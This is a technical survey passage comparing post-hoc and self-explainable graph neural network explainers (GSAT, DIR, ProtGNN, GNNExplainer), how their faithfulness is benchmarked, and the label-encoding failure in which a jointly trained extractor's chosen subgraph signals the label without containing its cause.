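The proof also fails when noise can change the label. It assumes $S^*$ carries no information beyond the label, but a noisy label doesn't determine which motif the graph contains. With two equally likely motifs and labels that flip 10% of the time, the motif scores $0.53 - \beta$. This is negative for any $\beta$ above 0.53, so passing on nothing is better. The problem matters less in the experiments, where $\beta$ is 0.04 for a graph with 25 edges. But those experiments minimise the bound, not the exact objective, so even a correct theorem would not guarantee what a trained network does.

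### DIR: changing the background

The calculation above uses the same proportions as Spurious-Motif, a dataset that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* to test whether networks learn shortcuts. Each of its 18,000 graphs joins a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a motif (a cycle, house or crane), and only the motif determines the label. In the training graphs, each motif appears with its matching base with probability $b$ and with each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. At $b = 0.9$, a network that recognised only the base would be right on 90% of the training graphs. In the test graphs, motifs and bases are paired at random, so the same network would be right a third of the time.

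The test graphs are also much larger, averaging 89 nodes compared with 25 in training, so a low test score may mean that a network learned the shortcut or that it cannot handle larger graphs.

Wu and colleagues propose DIR ("discovering invariant rationale"), which looks for a subgraph that predicts the label whatever the background. DIR takes this idea from causal inference and intervenes on the background. Jiang and colleagues define an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes determine it.

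A GNN first scores every edge. DIR takes the top 25% on this dataset as the proposed causal part and treats the rest as background. One classifier makes a prediction from the causal part and another from the background. DIR then pairs the causal part of each graph with backgrounds from other graphs, multiplying the causal part's class scores by a sigmoid of the background's scores. The label stays with the causal part. If $R_b$ is the average loss when every causal part has background $b$, the goal is

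$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_b[R_b] + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_b(R_b)$$

The variance term penalises a causal part whose predictions are accurate with some backgrounds and fail with others. After training, DIR predicts from the causal part alone. This ties the explanation to the prediction more closely than GSAT does, because an edge outside the causal part can affect the prediction only by influencing which edges the extractor selects.

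Wu and colleagues also explain how the background classifier steers training away from the shortcut. If a house is attached to a tree, the background already suggests the class "house", so the loss is small and the main network learns little from the example, but if the house is attached to a wheel, the background suggests the wrong class, so the loss is larger and the example affects training more.

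DIR's weakness is that it relies on the extractor's division of the graph. If the extractor selects the tree and treats the house as background, each swap moves the house away and leaves the "house" label with the tree. The tree still matches its label 90% of the time, so the swap does not expose the mistake. Selecting the house would allow a lower loss because it always matches the label, but ordinary training has that incentive too. DIR's theory assumes that exactly one subgraph meets its conditions. Wu and colleagues accept that there may be several in practice and would prefer the smallest, but finding it is computationally intractable, so they fix the size instead.

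Selecting a fixed share of edges causes trouble when graphs vary in size. A quarter of the edges is about 9 in an average training graph and 33 in an average test graph, but a house motif has only 6 edges, so most of what DIR selects in a large graph must be background. Even of its five highest-ranked edges, only 19% belonged to the motif at $b = 0.9$, and 26% when the training data had no bias. Wu and colleagues' attention and pooling baselines did worse, with 12% to 15% at $b = 0.9$.

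### Accuracy under a shortcut

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on Spurious-Motif with the same underlying network as DIR, and took the figures for the other methods from Wu and colleagues. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a general invariant-learning method.

| | No bias | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
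| IRM | 42.3 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| GSAT | – | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.1 |

At $b = 0.9$, ordinary training did no better than guessing among three classes, as we would expect from a network that had learned the base. GSAT scored almost 20 points higher. But ordinary training reached only 43.0% even when there was no shortcut to learn, so removing the shortcut can't explain GSAT's whole lead. Some of the lead probably comes from handling larger graphs better. GSAT's accuracy hardly changed as the bias increased, which is better evidence that it resists the shortcut.

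That steadiness did not hold for other networks. With a GIN, GSAT's accuracy fell from 52.7% at $b = 0.5$ to 44.2% at $b = 0.9$. At the higher bias, IB-subgraph reached 46.2% and DIR reached 37.6%, slightly below the plain GIN's 38.6%. Miao and colleagues also tried principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA), a more expressive design that pools messages in several ways. The plain PNA network scored 61.4% at $b = 0.9$, and adding GSAT reduced this to 57.0%. Changing the underlying network evidently affected accuracy more than making it self-explainable.

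The ablations raise doubts about how much the information penalty contributes to accuracy. With a GIN at $b = 0.9$, GSAT scored 49.8% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. With PNA, the penalty raised accuracy from 53.9% to 57.0%. These differences are within the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about 3 to 8 points. Replacing random edge dropping with fixed edge weights had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 38.0% with the GIN and 39.6% with PNA. Random dropping may help simply because it gives the classifier more varied training graphs, whether or not the bottleneck theory is right.

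Both methods also used validation graphs without the spurious correlation, and a user with biased data would not have such graphs. Wu and colleagues used accuracy on these graphs to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues used the same data split and reported results from the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

On real data, GSAT's constraint reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the HIV molecules, a GIN had an AUC of 76.7 out of 100 without GSAT and 76.5 with it, while PNA improved from 78.9 to 80.2. All these results date from 2022, and later designs such as GMT build on GSAT, so its scores don't reflect what self-explainable networks can do now.

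### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

Some self-explainable networks explain a prediction by pointing to similar examples. *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021) presents SE-GNN, which labels the nodes of a single graph. For each unlabelled node, it finds the $K$ most similar labelled nodes and averages their labels, weighting closer matches more heavily. If three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21. If only the first and last belong to class A, the network gives A a probability of 0.62.

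The neighbours' labels and weights fully determine the prediction, so the explanation is exact at this level. SE-GNN also matches the edges around one node to the edges around another to show why the two count as similar. But the similarity scores come from learned vectors, and the explanation doesn't show what made those vectors alike. The explanation can also be long. Dai and Wang used 25 to 50 neighbours on real data. SE-GNN's accuracy was close to a plain GCN's on the Cora citation network (80.4% against 80.8%) and somewhat higher on two others.

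ProtGNN, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, designed mainly for classifying whole graphs, compares the input with a few learned prototypes for each class. It turns the graph into a vector $h$ and measures its similarity to each prototype $p_k$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, h) = \log \frac{\lVert p_k - h \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert p_k - h \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. A final layer computes the class probabilities from these scores alone. Every few epochs, training replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest subgraph from a training graph of the same class, so that each prototype corresponds to an actual subgraph that users can look at.

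In the basic version, $h$ describes the whole input graph, so the similarity score doesn't show whether a house attached to a tree resembles a "house" prototype because of the house or the tree. An extended version, ProtGNN+, selects the part of the input most similar to each prototype and calculates the score from that part.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these explanations are better than post-hoc ones because the network uses them to classify. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites the ProtGNN paper when making both of the usual criticisms of post-hoc explainers, but reports that ProtGNN failed the paper's faithfulness test, which masks the prototypes that matter most for a class and checks whether the predictions change. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival network, and their test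 concerns whole classes rather than single predictions. Still, a prototype can be part of the calculation and make little difference to the result, for instance if other prototypes of the same class give similar scores.

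## Do the experiments show that post-hoc explanations departed from the model?

Miao and colleagues support their criticism of post-hoc explainers with an experiment in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. They trained plain GINs, explained them with three post-hoc methods, and compared the results with the explanations that three self-explainable networks produced for their own predictions. The table gives the AUC out of 100, where ranking edges at random scores 50. The edges counted as correct are those in the planted motif on the artificial graphs, the NO₂ and NH₂ groups on MUTAG, and the digit itself on MNIST-75sp, a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs of small image patches.

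| | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.5$ | Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 58.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| IB-subgraph | 86.1 | 91.0 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 47.3 |
| DIR | 82.8 | 64.4 | 32.4 | 78.2 | 49.1 |
| GSAT, trained from scratch | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 72.0 |
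| GSAT, fine-tuned from a trained GIN | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 83.6 |

On MUTAG, GSAT matched the chemists' groups almost perfectly, while the post-hoc explainers scored only 11 or 12 points better than random. But self-explainable models did not always score well. On Spurious-Motif at a bias of 0.9, the post-hoc PGExplainer did as well as GSAT trained from scratch and much better than DIR and IB-subgraph, two self-explainable models that both scored slightly worse than random.

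The rows also describe different networks. The post-hoc methods explained a GIN, whereas each self-explainable network explained its own predictions. If GSAT's network relied on the NO₂ groups and the GIN relied partly on something else, GSAT would score higher even if both explanations were perfectly faithful. The choice of network clearly could matter on MUTAG, where GNNExplainer and PGExplainer had both scored higher with the selected network that Luo and colleagues used (72.7 for GNNExplainer).

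### Explaining a network that can barely classify

The problem is most serious on Spurious-Motif. At a bias of 0.9, the plain GIN classified only 38.6% of the test graphs correctly, and guessing would get a third right. A network that recognised the motif in about 8% of the graphs and guessed on the rest would do equally well. The GIN had probably learned to rely on the base, which matched the motif in 90% of the training graphs, though Miao and colleagues did not test this inference from the accuracy figures. The larger size of the test graphs must also account for some of the errors, because the GIN reached only 39.9% at a bias of 0.5, where the shortcut was much weaker. Still, with accuracy this low, we have no reason to assume that the network used the motif.

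An explainer that always highlighted the motif would score 100. If the GIN relied entirely on the base, a faithful explainer would score close to 0. The actual scores were between 58.9 and 72.3. The explanations may be faithful if the GIN used some of both the motif and the base, but not if it ignored the motif.

Miao and colleagues also give results for the underlying network that DIR uses. As the bias rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of GNNExplainer's five highest-ranked edges that belonged to the motif fell from 20.3% to 6.6%, and accuracy under ordinary training fell to chance. This pattern would appear if the network relied more on the base as the base became a better guide to the label and GNNExplainer reported this faithfully, or if GNNExplainer simply got worse. Either would lower the benchmark's measure of explanation quality.

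For the self-explainable networks, agreement with the motif was a poor guide to accuracy:

| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.9$ | Agreement with the motif (AUC) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 39.7 |
| GSAT, trained from scratch | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| DIR | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| IB-subgraph | 47.3 | 46.2 |

Fine-tuned GSAT had the best explanations but was barely more accurate than the plain GIN, while IB-subgraph had the worst explanations and the highest accuracy. The motif alone determines the label, so a classifier that could recognize the motifs fine-tuned GSAT highlighted should have scored far above 39.7% accuracy. GSAT's classifier may have been less accurate on the larger graphs. It may also have been using the base, since it receives many of the edges outside the explanation.

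Fine-tuned GSAT cannot show what the original GIN used either, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and the explanations describe the changed network. Miao and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to interpret a trained network, but at a bias of 0.5 it raised accuracy from 39.9% to 46.6%, so the fine-tuned network made different predictions on some of the graphs.

The digit graphs are a clearer example of an accurate network with an implausible explanation. DIR recognised 88.5% of the digits, but its explanations scored only 32.4, which means it tended to rank the background above the digit. The low score doesn't show that DIR's classifier used something other than the explanation, because the classifier predicts only from the part of the graph that the extractor selects. The background also reveals the digit's shape, so a network can learn to recognise a digit from its outline.

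### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for post-hoc explainers, make the general objection that a trained network may never have used the subgraph that researchers planted as the correct explanation, citing Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Testing only accurate networks reduces this risk, but an accurate network may still solve the task in a way that doesn't match the planted subgraph.

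For example, a network could classify every graph in BA-2Motifs correctly by detecting the house and predicting "ring" whenever the house is absent. Its "ring" predictions would then depend on the absence of a house, not on the ring's edges, but the answer key still lists the ring as the correct explanation for that class. A faithful explainer might give every edge the same weight and score 50, while an explainer that highlighted the ring would score 100 for reporting structure the network didn't use.

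*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) addresses some of these difficulties in a comparison of twelve explainers on eight types of network. Longa and colleagues adapted one of their six datasets, Infection, from Faber and his coauthors. It is a directed random graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. The network must classify each node as infected, one or two steps from an infected node, or further away. A node in the middle group may have several infected nodes nearby, and any one path from an infected node is enough to justify the label. Longa and colleagues therefore accept every such path as correct and score the explanation against the one it matches best. For a node in the last group, the correct explanation is the whole set of paths of up to two steps that lead to it, because the network has to rule out infection on all of them.

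Longa and colleagues also exclude any network with a training accuracy below 95%, and they explain only correct predictions. The GINs that Miao and colleagues explained on MUTAG, with an accuracy of about 90%, would probably not have qualified. Neither would a network that had learned only the base in Spurious-Motif at a bias of 0.9, since it would be right on 90% of the training graphs. At a bias of 0.97 the same kind of network would pass, so the threshold doesn't exclude networks that rely on a shortcut that works nearly all the time.

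Their other precaution is to score plausibility (how well an explanation matches the expected answer) separately from fidelity (how well it preserves the network's predictions), so that agreement with the answer key isn't mistaken for agreement with the network. GraphConv networks came first overall on both measures, but with a different explainer for each. Their rankings of networks and explainers count only the class with the best score, so a network doesn't lose points for reaching one of its answers by default. The drawback is that a poor explanation of the default answer's class doesn't lose points either.

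### Planting edges that change the prediction

A better test would use structure that we have independent reason to think the network relied on. Rathee and colleagues tried to create such structure in Cora and CiteSeer, two citation graphs where each node is a paper labelled with its topic. They took papers that the trained network had misclassified and connected each of them to ten training papers with the correct topic. They then retrained the network on the altered graph, kept only the papers that it now classified correctly, and checked whether explainers could find the added edges, which they call decoys.

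On Cora, the decoys led a GCN to classify correctly 79 of the 88 papers it had misclassified. GNNExplainer ranked 84% of the decoys among its top 20 nodes. Its precision was 42% out of a possible 50%, because only ten of the 20 nodes could be decoys. Plain gradients found 46% of the decoys, Integrated Gradients 32% and PGM-Explainer 22%. GNNExplainer also did best with a graph attention network (GAT), finding 88% of the decoys, and it had the best results on CiteSeer.

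This result counts against the claim that post-hoc explainers in general cannot identify what a network uses. GNNExplainer was applied after training and still recovered most of the edges that had apparently changed the network's answers. The other methods' poor results are mainly evidence that they missed parts of the graph that the network used. About 15 of the 20 nodes selected by plain gradients were not decoys, but they may still have contributed to the prediction, so we can't count them as unused structure.

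The test assumes that the network used all ten decoys. If three were enough to change a prediction, an explainer that returned only those three would have a recall of 30%, even if it had found everything the network needed. Retraining also changed the weights, and a paper's classification may have improved partly because its neighbours had gained decoys of their own. A more direct test would be to remove the ten edges from the retrained network's input and check whether the old error returned. Rathee and colleagues advise care with this measure because it isn't always easy to plant a correlation that changes a network's decision.

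### Removing the words an explainer highlights

The same benchmark contains stronger evidence against post-hoc explainers. Rathee and colleagues turned film reviews into graphs of words and trained networks to recognise whether each review was positive or negative. They ran the network with only the highest-ranked words and again with those words removed, averaging the change in predicted probability over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Human annotators had marked the passages that justified each label, so Rathee and colleagues could also measure the plausibility of the explanations.

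The table shows four explainers applied to a GCN. CAM (class activation mapping) scores nodes with the weights of the network's last layer, and Grad-CAM is a version that uses gradients. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when an explainer ranks the annotators' words near the top.

| | Fall in probability with only the explanation kept (lower is better) | Fall in probability with the explanation removed (higher is better) | Agreement with annotators |
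|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| CAM | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Plain gradients | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Removing the words GNNExplainer selected had almost no effect on the average prediction, and keeping only those words lowered the probability by 0.56. Removing the words that plain gradients selected lowered it by 0.39, so GNNExplainer had ranked some words that mattered too low. Repetition in the reviews therefore doesn't fully explain GNNExplainer's result, although it might leave enough relevant words to support a prediction after others are removed. For this network, GNNExplainer seems to have selected words that played little part in the prediction.

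Comparing the explanations with the annotators' choices would not have revealed the problem. GNNExplainer matched those choices slightly better than plain gradients did, and CAM matched them better still, even though it failed both tests of faithfulness. A developer who judged these explainers by how sensible their results looked would have preferred CAM to plain gradients.

There are some reasons for caution. GNNExplainer gives weights to edges, and Rathee and colleagues converted these into word weights by splitting each edge's weight equally between its two ends. The test also left out the mask over word features that GNNExplainer had learned at the same time, and they suggest that the edge and feature masks may not work separately. The network's response to incomplete reviews may also have affected the scores. The result depended on the network too, since GNNExplainer did about as well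 as plain gradients when both explained a GIN (0.24 and 0.32, against 0.25 and 0.31).

On the citation networks, the ranking was reversed. The test there kept the features that an explainer had marked as important and replaced the others with values drawn at random from the data. With a GCN on Cora, the predicted class stayed the same 71% of the time for GNNExplainer and 15% of the time for plain gradients, the same rate as for an empty explanation. Some of that difference may come from the size of the weights rather than their order, because the test mixes more noise into features with lower weights. An explainer that ranked the features correctly but gave them all very small weights would leave the network with mostly noise. Rathee and colleagues conclude that no explainer is best overall, and their results don't support a single verdict on post-hoc methods as a group.

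### A network that scores highest without a house

Researchers can also search for patterns that the network responds to and check whether they resemble the planted motif. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) did this using a graph with 10,000 base nodes and 1,000 houses. In each house, the tip of the roof was type A, the two ends of the beam were type B and the two bottom corners were type C. The base nodes were a random mixture of these types and a fourth, type D. The network was trained to classify whether each B node belonged to a house, and it was right about 97% of the time.

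Köhler and Heindorf's method explains the network as a whole with logical descriptions such as "a B node with an A neighbour and a C neighbour". It starts with simple descriptions, extends them at random, and keeps the best. They tried two ways of choosing the best. In one, they generated graphs that fit each description and favoured the descriptions whose graphs gave the highest network output for "in a house". In the other, they favoured descriptions that matched the network's predictions on a separate set of graphs.

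The highest output was 12.52, for a graph that lacked the house and contained D nodes, which never occur in the house. Three descriptions of the house reached at most 2.35. Removing the edges between B and D nodes from the top-scoring graph cut its output to 5.87, a larger fall than for any other type of edge. Köhler and Heindorf conclude that the network had learned spurious correlations.

That interpretation fits poorly with how they built the data. Each new base node was attached by three edges, and 40% of base nodes were type D, so at least about 78% of the B nodes in the base should have had a D neighbour. Only one edge connected each house to the base, so at most about 20% of the B nodes in houses could have had one. A D neighbour was therefore evidence that a node was *not* in a house, and a network that learned this correlation would lower its output rather than raise it. More likely,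 the network was responding strangely to a graph unlike any in its training data, as the triangle network did to the two-edge path. Removing the B–D edges also disconnects whatever lies beyond the D nodes, which may explain part of the fall.

The results also don't show that the network ignored the house. Removing the house's A–B edges lowered the output by 4.8, and removing its B–B edges lowered it by 4.4. The three descriptions of the house agreed with 93% to 96% of the network's predictions on new graphs. The network's accuracy of about 97% weakens this evidence, because any rule that gave nearly correct labels would agree with most of the network's predictions, whether or not the network followed it.

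The comparison does show a weakness in one type of post-hoc explanation. Descriptions chosen for their high output agreed with only about 50% of the network's predictions, which is no better than guessing when half the nodes are in houses. Those chosen for agreement reached 97% and matched the house. Both searches examined the same trained network without access to its internals. The first failed to explain ordinary predictions because it looked for the graphs that produced the strongest response. Köhler and Heindorf point out that existing methods for explaining whole networks use the same objective.

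### Explanations that change between training runs

Critics also cite instability as evidence against post-hoc explainers. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, edges join nodes at random. In a Barabási–Albert graph, each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours, which produces a few highly connected hubs. Neither type has a distinctive subgraph for an explainer to find, so they examined GNNExplainer's scores for four features of each node: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are connected to each other) and its core number.

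Every graph neural network was 100% accurate, but the importance of the features varied with the type of neural network, the number of layers, the length of the hidden vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov had expected degree to be the most important feature, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. With a GCN, the core number and the neighbours' average degree were usually at least as important as degree. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov repeated the test on randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and a network of US airports, and found even more variation.

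The expectation about degree serves as a standard for judging the explanations, and it may be wrong. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph attaches by three edges, nearly every node has a core number of exactly 3. Almost every node has at least three neighbours in the whole graph, but no subgraph exists where every node has at least four, because the newest node in any subgraph has at most three edges to older ones. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, core numbers vary from node to node. A network could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart by core number alone, and in that case GNNExplainer would be right to report it.

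As in the GSAT experiment, each new random seed changed both the network and the explainer's starting point, and Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov accept that either could have caused the variation. Stable explanations wouldn't have been strong evidence of accuracy either, since an explainer that always gave every feature equal importance would be stable even if each network used only one feature. The instability across retrained networks supports the study's more limited conclusion that researchers shouldn't treat one network's important features as general facts about the graphs, but it doesn't show that GNNExplainer misidentified the features that any of the networks used.

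A researcher can separate the two causes by keeping the network fixed and changing only the explainer's seed. Any disagreement between explanations must then come from the explainer, as when GNNExplainer highlighted different phrases of the same film review in different runs. Both explanations may still be partly right. If a graph contains two triangles and the network needs only one, the explainer may pick either. The researcher would need to remove each triangle separately, and then both together, to find out how the network used them.

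Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, found that small, carefully chosen changes to a graph's edges can drastically alter post-hoc explanations while the network's predictions stay the same. But the network may reach the same prediction in a different way. If we remove an edge from the only triangle in a graph and add an edge that completes a triangle elsewhere, the triangle network will give the same answer, but a faithful explanation will have to change.

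## Can a self-explainable network hide what it used?

In a self-explainable network, the classifier predicts from the explanation, but the extractor that selects the explanation receives the whole graph. The extractor can therefore infer the label from the whole graph and encode it in its choice of subgraph, even though the subgraph's contents may have nothing to do with the label. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, prove that several well-known designs can do this without losing accuracy, and they found trained networks that appear to do it.

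### A green node that means "red"

Their main example is a dataset of graphs made up of red and blue nodes. The label is "blue" if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and "red" otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no edges. Since both appear in every graph, their presence doesn't help predict the label.

Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then passes on only the green node if there are more red nodes and only the violet node if there are more blue ones. The classifier learns to predict "red" from the green node and "blue" from the violet node. Given three red nodes and two blue ones, the network correctly predicts "red", and its explanation is the green node. If we swapped green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier, the network would be just as accurate, but its explanation for "red" would be the violet node.

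This is label encoding. The explanation is faulty because it omits the red and blue nodes, which determined the prediction. The green node is not quite unused structure, since the classifier could not make the prediction without it.

Azzolin and colleagues call the green and violet nodes an anchor set, a set with one node for each class, all of which appear in every graph. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that the extractor gives each node either the top score or a baseline score. Under those conditions, an extractor that picks the anchor node for the correct class, paired with a classifier that predicts the class from that node, achieves the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this solution. It covers GSAT, LRI, CAL, a version of GMT, and SMGNN, which penalises the sum of its node scores and any score that isn't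 close to 0 or 1.

In the proof for GSAT, which here scores nodes instead of edges, only nodes with a score of 1 add to the penalty, by 0.36 each at the default keep-rate of 0.7. Confident, correct answers reduce the prediction loss to zero. Azzolin and colleagues assume that the explanation contains at least one node, so the penalty is at least 0.36, which the green-or-violet code achieves. Highlighting all five red and blue nodes in our example would give a penalty of 1.78. A second theorem extends the result from single nodes to subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. If the uninformative subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the code does at least as well as that explanation.

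The proof assumes the classifier can compare the two anchor nodes' scores directly. If GSAT kept or dropped each node at random, the "wrong" anchor node would be kept 70% of the time, and a classifier that used just the two anchor nodes would be right only 65% of the time. Azzolin and colleagues' networks multiply each node's vector by its score, so the classifier can read the scores. GSAT's classifier also receives the red and blue nodes at a reduced weight, so it could count them itself, and the explanation would still leave them out.

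### Why the objective does not separate the code from the cause

GSAT's information bottleneck is supposed to favour the causal subgraph, but it gives label encoding the same score. Suppose there is no noise, so that the graph determines the label $Y$, and let $S$ be the anchor node that the extractor passes on. There is one anchor node for each label, so $S$ carries all the information about the label, and $I(S;Y) = H(Y)$. The graph also determines $S$, so $I(S;G) = H(S) = H(Y)$. The score is therefore

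$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(S;G) = H(Y) - \beta\, H(Y) = (1-\beta)\,H(Y)$$

Under the assumptions of GSAT's theorem, the causal subgraph also corresponds one-to-one with the label, so the same steps give it the same score. In the earlier example with three motifs, the motif scored 0.79 at $\beta = 0.5$, and a code made of three anchor nodes would score the same.

No value of $\beta$ can break this tie, because mutual information depends on which graphs lead to the same output, and how often, but not on what the output contains. If the extractor replaced every house with a green node and every ring with a violet one, neither term would change.

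When a label has several causes, the code scores higher than the true cause. In the solubility example, the true chemical group scored 0.25 at $\beta = 0.5$, because it also reveals which of two groups made a molecule insoluble. A code with one signal for "soluble" and another for "insoluble" carries 1 bit about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so it scores 0.5.

### The same problem in text and images

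*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had already described this failure in text classification and called it degeneration. The paper studied systems in which a generator selects words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words. In its simplest example, the generator selects the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, so the predictor can classify the text from the selected word's position alone.

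A separate predictor was trained on the unselected words to measure how much evidence the generator had left behind. The texts were sentences about a beer's appearance, and the generator selected about eight words from each. When the generator also received a label predicted from the full text, the main predictor was 87.0% accurate, about the same as a classifier that used all the words. But the separate predictor reached 85.8% on the leftover words, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random, so removing the words selected as reasons took away less evidence than removing random words.

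Their remedy is to train the generator to make the separate predictor fail. This cut accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6% and lowered the main predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points. It should also work against the green-and-violet code, because the separate predictor could get the answer from the leftover red and blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues object that the remedy encourages an extractor to include everything that correlates with the label, even redundant and spurious structure. They also suggest that it may not be enough, citing their results with DIR, which has a similar second classifier. But DIR doesn't directly reward its extractor for making that classifier fail, so those results are a weak test of the remedy.

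In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel. One pixel's brightness reveals very little about a digit, but the selector can choose among 784 pixels, so its choice can encode which of the ten digits the image shows. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for this kind of joint training never selects more than one feature.

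They then trained an evaluator on random subsets of pixels, so that it learned to identify the digit from the visible pixels and could not learn L2X's code. Given the pixels L2X had selected, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same check.

Joint training can also produce a sensible-looking explanation that omits part of the reasoning. Jethani and colleagues built datasets in which one feature, the switch, controls which group of other features determines the label. A selector can use the switch to pick the right group and pass on only that group, because the predictor can infer the switch's setting from the group it receives. In medicine, a blood test might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray matters for a patient's prognosis,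 but the explanation would show only the relevant scan or X-ray. Three jointly trained methods included the switch between 24% and 62% of the time, while a method with a separately trained predictor always included it.

### Keeping the explanation and varying everything else

Deleting the explanation does not expose label encoding. If we delete the green node, the classifier loses its signal and can no longer answer, so the node appears to be necessary. A better test is to keep the explanation and change the rest of the graph. If the explanation $R$ really is enough to settle the answer, the network $f$ should give the same answer on any part of the graph $G$ that contains $R$. Azzolin and colleagues' extension sufficiency test (EST) looks for the largest change:

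$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $f$ includes the extractor, which chooses a subgraph again each time $f$ is run. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so in practice the test samples 50. It randomly removes nodes and edges outside the explanation, each with probability one half, and rejects the explanation if any sample changes the predicted class or makes the prediction very uncertain.

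If a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, EST can remove two red nodes, and the network then predicts "blue" even though the green node is still there. Fidelity− doesn't detect the problem because it keeps only the explanation, which is the green node. That leaves zero red and zero blue nodes, and the network predicts "red" when the counts are tied. Robust Fidelity− doesn't detect it either, because it removes only edges, which doesn't affect the count.

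To compare the tests on explanations known to be wrong, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to classify correctly while presenting uninformative nodes, chosen in advance, as their explanations. These nodes included background patches in digit graphs and punctuation in sentiment graphs. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched these nodes with an F1 of at least 92%, and accuracy was never more than 2 points below that of a normally trained network. The exception was SMGNN on sentiment graphs, where the test graphs were unlike the training graphs and the F1 was 59%. Planting a false explanation requires control over training, so the risk is greatest when a company supplies both a model and its explanations.

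The planted explanation can also be plausible to people. In another experiment, each digit image had patches in two corners whose colour depended on the digit. The networks' explanations marked the digit, with an F1 of about 99%. But when Azzolin and colleagues swapped the colours for those of another digit, accuracy fell to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, so the networks needed both the digit and the colour, but their explanations included only the digit.

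The table shows the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each test rejected. The last two columns come from networks trained to present everything relevant to the task, so a good test should reject almost none of their explanations. "Complement swap" keeps the explanation and replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label.

| Test | Planted: coloured nodes | Planted: digits | Planted: molecules | Planted: sentiment | Sufficient: coloured nodes | Sufficient: digits |
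|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Complement swap | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 78 | 35 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 | 1 | 5 |

EST did best overall. Complement swapping rejected slightly more of the planted explanations for molecules, but it also rejected 78% of the sufficient explanations for coloured nodes, so its rejections are unreliable. Azzolin and colleagues scored every test by its worst sample, so EST's lead comes from the wider range of changes it makes. Their version of robust Fidelity− may differ from the original, because they describe removing each edge outside the explanation with a probability of 0.9, whereas the original experiments kept each one with that probability.

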